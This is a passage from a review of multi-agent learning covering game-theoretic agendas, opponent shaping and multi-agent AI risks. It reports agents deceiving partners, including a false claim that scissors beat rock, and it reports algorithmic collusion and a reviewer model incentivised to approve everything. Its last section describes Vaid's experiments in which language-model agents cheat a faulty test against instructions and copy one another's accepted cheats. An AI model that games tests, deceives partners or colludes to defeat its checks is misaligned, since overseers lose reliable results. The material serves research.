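$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

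The sum measures how well things have recently gone for agent 1, and $A^2_t$ measures how good agent 1's current action is for agent 2. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and the sum is 2, the new advantage is 1.5, so training encourages the generous action. If the sum is −2, the new advantage is −2.5, and training discourages it. The rule favours helping a partner when things have gone well and withholding help when they have not. It assumes that the partner chooses better actions more often, and it needs the partner's advantages only during training.

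Piche and colleagues tested it in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and the winning card determines who values the coins more. The players exchange a message and then say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to their request. The best plan is to be honest about the cards and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 points per round as the cards change.

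Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play greedily, reporting their cards truthfully and then asking for all the coins. The table shows average scores for seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's score | Player 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Trained on the total reward** | Trained on the total reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
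| **Trained on the total reward** | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Trained on the total reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximize the total reward of all players do best when the other players are trained the same way, but greedy players can easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn somewhat less together but are harder to exploit, and they exploit players that always cooperate to some extent.

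The researchers also trained new agents against agents that had stopped learning. One new agent learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied the more aggressive kind of shaping. Two copies of a small Gemma model played repeated matrix games. One copy updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average rewards per round.

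| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Matching Pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper improved both players' results in the stag hunt, where their interests aligned, and exploited its partner in the other games. Some of these gains reflect how poorly the partner learned. The partner could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and could have broken even in Matching Pennies by choosing at random. A learner with low regret would have avoided most of these losses, but it would also not have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

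### What nobody has proved

The main convergence result, proved by Letcher and colleagues, is that Stable Opponent Shaping converges to a stable point if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. The theorem doesn't determine which point the players will reach from elsewhere, or guarantee that it will be a cooperative one. Meulemans and colleagues proved that COALA-PG estimates its gradient without bias when the other players' learning rules stay fixed. That condition fails when several agents use COALA-PG on one another, and the evidence that they cooperate is experimental.

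Reliability is also a problem. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. When they tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. Different settings might have worked, but the team did not test any. They also offer no worst-case guarantee for their agents, partly because it is unclear what such a guarantee should be outside zero-sum games. An agent that never loses to a greedy partner may have to refuse some offers that would leave both better off.

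## What a sorting by rewards leaves out

Sorting games by how agents' rewards relate leaves open what a learning algorithm is for. Shoham and colleagues argued that researchers have to decide this first, because those studying the same kind of game often pursue different goals without stating them. In many of the papers they reviewed, researchers proposed a learning rule and then examined whether two copies of it would converge to a Nash equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues thought this a poor goal in itself, since it doesn't account for how much reward the learners earn or how the rule does against anything but a copy of itself.

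They could make sense of five goals, which they called agendas, each with its own test of success.

| Agenda | What researchers want | How to judge a learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | A way to compute an equilibrium or another property of a game | Whether it finds the right answer, and how quickly and simply |
| **Descriptive** | A model of how people, animals or organisations learn | How closely it matches their behaviour, usually in experiments |
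| **Normative** | Learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another | Whether any player would gain by switching to another rule |
| **Prescriptive, cooperative** | Decentralised control of a single system | The value of the joint policy, and the computation, communication and time it takes to learn |
| **Prescriptive, non-cooperative** | High reward for one agent among other learners | The reward it earns against a plausible class of opponents |

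A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another in the same game. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play is a simple way to compute the equilibrium, but it is bad advice for a player because an opponent can predict its moves. Whether people learn this way is a separate question that only experiments can settle.

For the non-cooperative agenda, researchers also have to define "high reward". In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso required a learner to settle on a fixed policy, and to find a best response whenever its opponent settled too. Shoham and colleagues considered this too weak, because many opponents never settle, and too strong, because an exact best response may be unattainable. Powers and Shoham proposed three conditions instead. The learner must do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, earn close to its guaranteed minimum against everyone else,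 and do well against copies of itself. They presented an algorithm that provably meets all three in two-player repeated games when the chosen class consists of opponents that never change their policies.

This scheme still uses the reward classes. Shoham and colleagues model the cooperative agenda as a game with a common payoff. They see little use for equilibrium analysis there, because the agents cannot deviate from the algorithm their designer gives them.

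### Replies from engineers and economists

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several replies in 2007. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that game theory is too narrow a frame. His example was simulated robot soccer, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must choose an action ten times a second. Formally this is a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding its equilibria. His own players learned only parts of the task, such as how and where to pass, and the hard decision was which parts to learn. Knowing that soccer is a zero-sum game between two teams does not help much with that decision.

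Stone also considered it an open question whether multi-agent learning could work at all in such complex settings. The programs that now play StarCraft, Stratego and Diplomacy show that it can, at least where a good simulator exists. They also weaken his case against game theory. Nobody can compute an equilibrium of full Stratego, yet Ataraxos learned the game with an update rule that comes from a convergence theorem about small zero-sum games.

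Shoham and colleagues warned against relying on equilibria in complex games, citing a rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants. The winner claimed to read opponents' minds, and winners of such events never play the equilibrium policy. The economists Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* that the test is whether any strategy would do better on average against the whole field, since somebody would win even if everyone chose at random. Suppose a third of the entrants always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors. Each of them is completely predictable, but a newcomer who cannot tell them apart still only breaks even on average.

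Fudenberg and Levine rejected the normative agenda because it begs the question. It assumes that the learning rules start in equilibrium, while economists want to know when play will come to resemble one. They cared most about describing and predicting behaviour, but they thought the agendas could help one another. People's ways of learning have developed over a long time, so a rule that earns a high reward may also be a good description of how people learn.

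They also pointed out that the same payoffs can call for different behaviour in different settings, which a sorting by rewards puts in the same class. In the game with Up and Down, player 1 gives up a point per round to teach player 2 to play Right. This is worthwhile if the same two players meet every round. If player 1 instead meets a random member of a population of 1,000 each round, it meets the same player again only about once in 1,000 rounds, and its teaching mostly benefits others. Player 1 then does best to take the higher reward now, unless it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

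Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, found the five agendas helpful but doubted that all work could be sorted into them. They compared the field to a stew in which every ingredient takes on the flavour of the others. In the systems they wanted to build, an agent cooperates with some peers and competes with others, and these relationships change with its goals and resources. The two prescriptive agendas therefore merge. Tuyls and Parsons borrowed an example from Rosenschein and Zlotkin in which parents who each want only to get their own children to school quickly end up sharing the driving. From a distance, this looks like distributed control of a single system, although the parents have no common reward.

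Tuyls and Parsons add that a designer often controls only the rules of interaction, not the agents. They describe a simulation in which traders could switch between a few bidding strategies. Half the traders started with an automated strategy and half with one that mimics people. All of them ended up with the automated strategy when the market matched buyers with sellers at set times, and with the human-like one when it matched them continuously. The analysis computes an equilibrium and describes how traders adapt, so it contributes to both the computational and descriptive agendas.

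### Sorting by information and by training

People who build multi-agent systems often start with what information the agents have. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a central question is how much global information to use in training and how much each agent can rely on when it acts. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts algorithms this way. A single controller can train and act with all agents' information. QMIX and MAPPO train with it but act without it, and independent learners never have it.

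Information can matter more than the reward class. Go and Stratego are both two-player zero-sum games, but the search that works in Go fails in Stratego because the pieces are hidden. Planning for two agents with identical rewards is easy if both see the full state, but NEXP-complete if each sees only part of it.

Central training with decentralised execution is the dominant arrangement in current research, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025). But it requires someone to collect every agent's data during training, which privacy may rule out. Rival firms are also unlikely to hand over their data, so the agents' interests partly determine which kinds of training are possible.

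*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) uses three categories, two based on how agents communicate and one on their rewards. In federated learning, agents keep their data private and send only their network parameters to a server, which averages them and sends back the result. In decentralised learning, agents exchange parameters directly with their neighbours. The third category, noncooperative learning, is based on rewards. Agents in decentralised learning may also have individual rewards, so the categories can overlap.

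One can also sort learners by how they deal with partners that change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, distinguish five approaches, in order of sophistication:

1. Ignore the change and treat the environment as fixed.
2. Forget old experience, so that recent behaviour counts for more.
3. Prepare for a particular kind of opponent, as minimax-Q does for one that always picks the worst action for the learner.
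4. Learn a model of what the others do.
5. Reason about how the others reason, including what they expect of the learner.

All five are possible in any reward class, but each works better in some classes than in others. Preparing for the worst is safe in a zero-sum game but does badly in the concert game.

### How far rewards dictate the method

The same training method now gives the best results in a two-player zero-sum game (Stratego), a purely cooperative one (Hanabi) and a game between two teams (*dou dizhu*). In two-player Hanabi, Sokota and colleagues also needed about a hundredth of the computation behind the previous best program. All three games have hidden information and a fast, accurate simulator. This result would be very surprising if the reward class dictated the training method.

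None of these games is mixed-sum, however. Shoham and colleagues noticed in 2006 that extensions of Q-learning did well in zero-sum and common-payoff games and less well in general-sum ones, and twenty years later the new recipe's successes show the same gap. This could mean that mixed interests need different methods, or just that nobody has tried hard enough to make the new recipe work for them.

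Training pulled Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, towards human play because it had to fit in with people's conventions. Ataraxos had no such need, and its training pulled it towards random play. The need to fit in also arises in pure cooperation, and researchers used a similar pull to build stand-ins for human Hanabi players. So the choice of method seems to depend less on the rewards than on whether an agent has to coordinate with partners it didn't train with.

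The reward class matters more for testing. A Stratego program with low exploitability is safe against any opponent, but a Hanabi program's score always depends on its partners.

### The interests of designers and outsiders

The classes describe how agents' rewards relate to one another, but leave out the people who build the agents and those affected by their behaviour. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore also ask, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

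| Agents' objectives | Failure when people want cooperation | Failure when people want competition |
|---|---|---|
| **The same** | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| **Partly conflicting** | Conflict | Collusion |

"Conflict" here means any outcome of a mixed-sum game that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, so it covers overfishing a lake as well as war. Hammond and colleagues leave out the case where fully opposed agents ought to cooperate, because neither agent could gain except at the other's expense.

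Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that shared the aim of making way for emergency vehicles. They trained one model to pull over to the right, following US rules, and the other to the left, following Indian ones. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. They expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' aims are at odds with the outcome people want.

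Collusion shows most clearly that the reward classes leave out effects on people outside the game. Suppose two petrol stations face the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means charging high prices. Each earns 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low ones. Any method that gets them from 1 to 3 has solved their social dilemma, and a researcher who measured success by their total reward would record an improvement, even though customers pay more.

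Something like this may have happened in Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an analysis by Assad and colleagues (2020), which found that adoption raised profit margins by 9% in markets with any competition and by 28% in markets with two competitors. The stations chose whether to adopt the algorithms, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the pattern is what one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

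A defender of the reward classes could answer that the customers belong in the game, as a player who makes no choices and loses what the stations gain. The game would then include the interests of all three. This works if somebody can write down what the outsiders want. Writing down the designer's own wishes is much harder, because the agents' rewards are usually already the designer's best attempt to do so. Agents that share a flawed reward are perfectly aligned with one another but, as Hammond and colleagues put it, jointly misaligned.

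The same problem can undermine attempts to use one AI system to check another. Suppose one model writes code, a second model approves or rejects it, and both earn a reward for every approval. This game is purely cooperative, and the models earn the most reward if the second approves everything.

Agents can also fail together without any common purpose. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that depend little on the agents' incentives, including how errors spread through networks of similar agents. Suppose five checkers each miss a fault 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses about 0.9% of faults. If the five are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority misses 10%, even though the rewards are the same.

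### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether language-model agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Most agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

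When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, where a program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied among other models. gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no cheat in the record and 86% with one accepted cheat, while gpt-5.6-terra cheated 17% and 58% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

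A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

Cheating also carried over to a new problem whose record was empty. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The gap shrank to seven percentage points (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

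In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Some of this gap may have other causes, since in a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

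The agents' rewards don't explain this spread. Each agent worked on its own copy of a problem, and its result did not depend on what its teammates did, so in the terms of game theory there was hardly a game. The agents gave one another only information, namely code that passed the test and a hint about what the system allowed. The "accepted" label may have changed what they believed would be rewarded, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

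Vaid never varied reward alignment, so the experiments don't show whether it affects cheating. Finding out would require comparing teams that share a reward, rivals competing for a single prize, and perhaps agents that earn something for reporting a cheat. The models' weights were also fixed, so the agents picked up the cheat from the text in their context, not through reinforcement learning. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

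Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came early. When the record had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, so that a cheat never gets the label that leads other agents to copy it.
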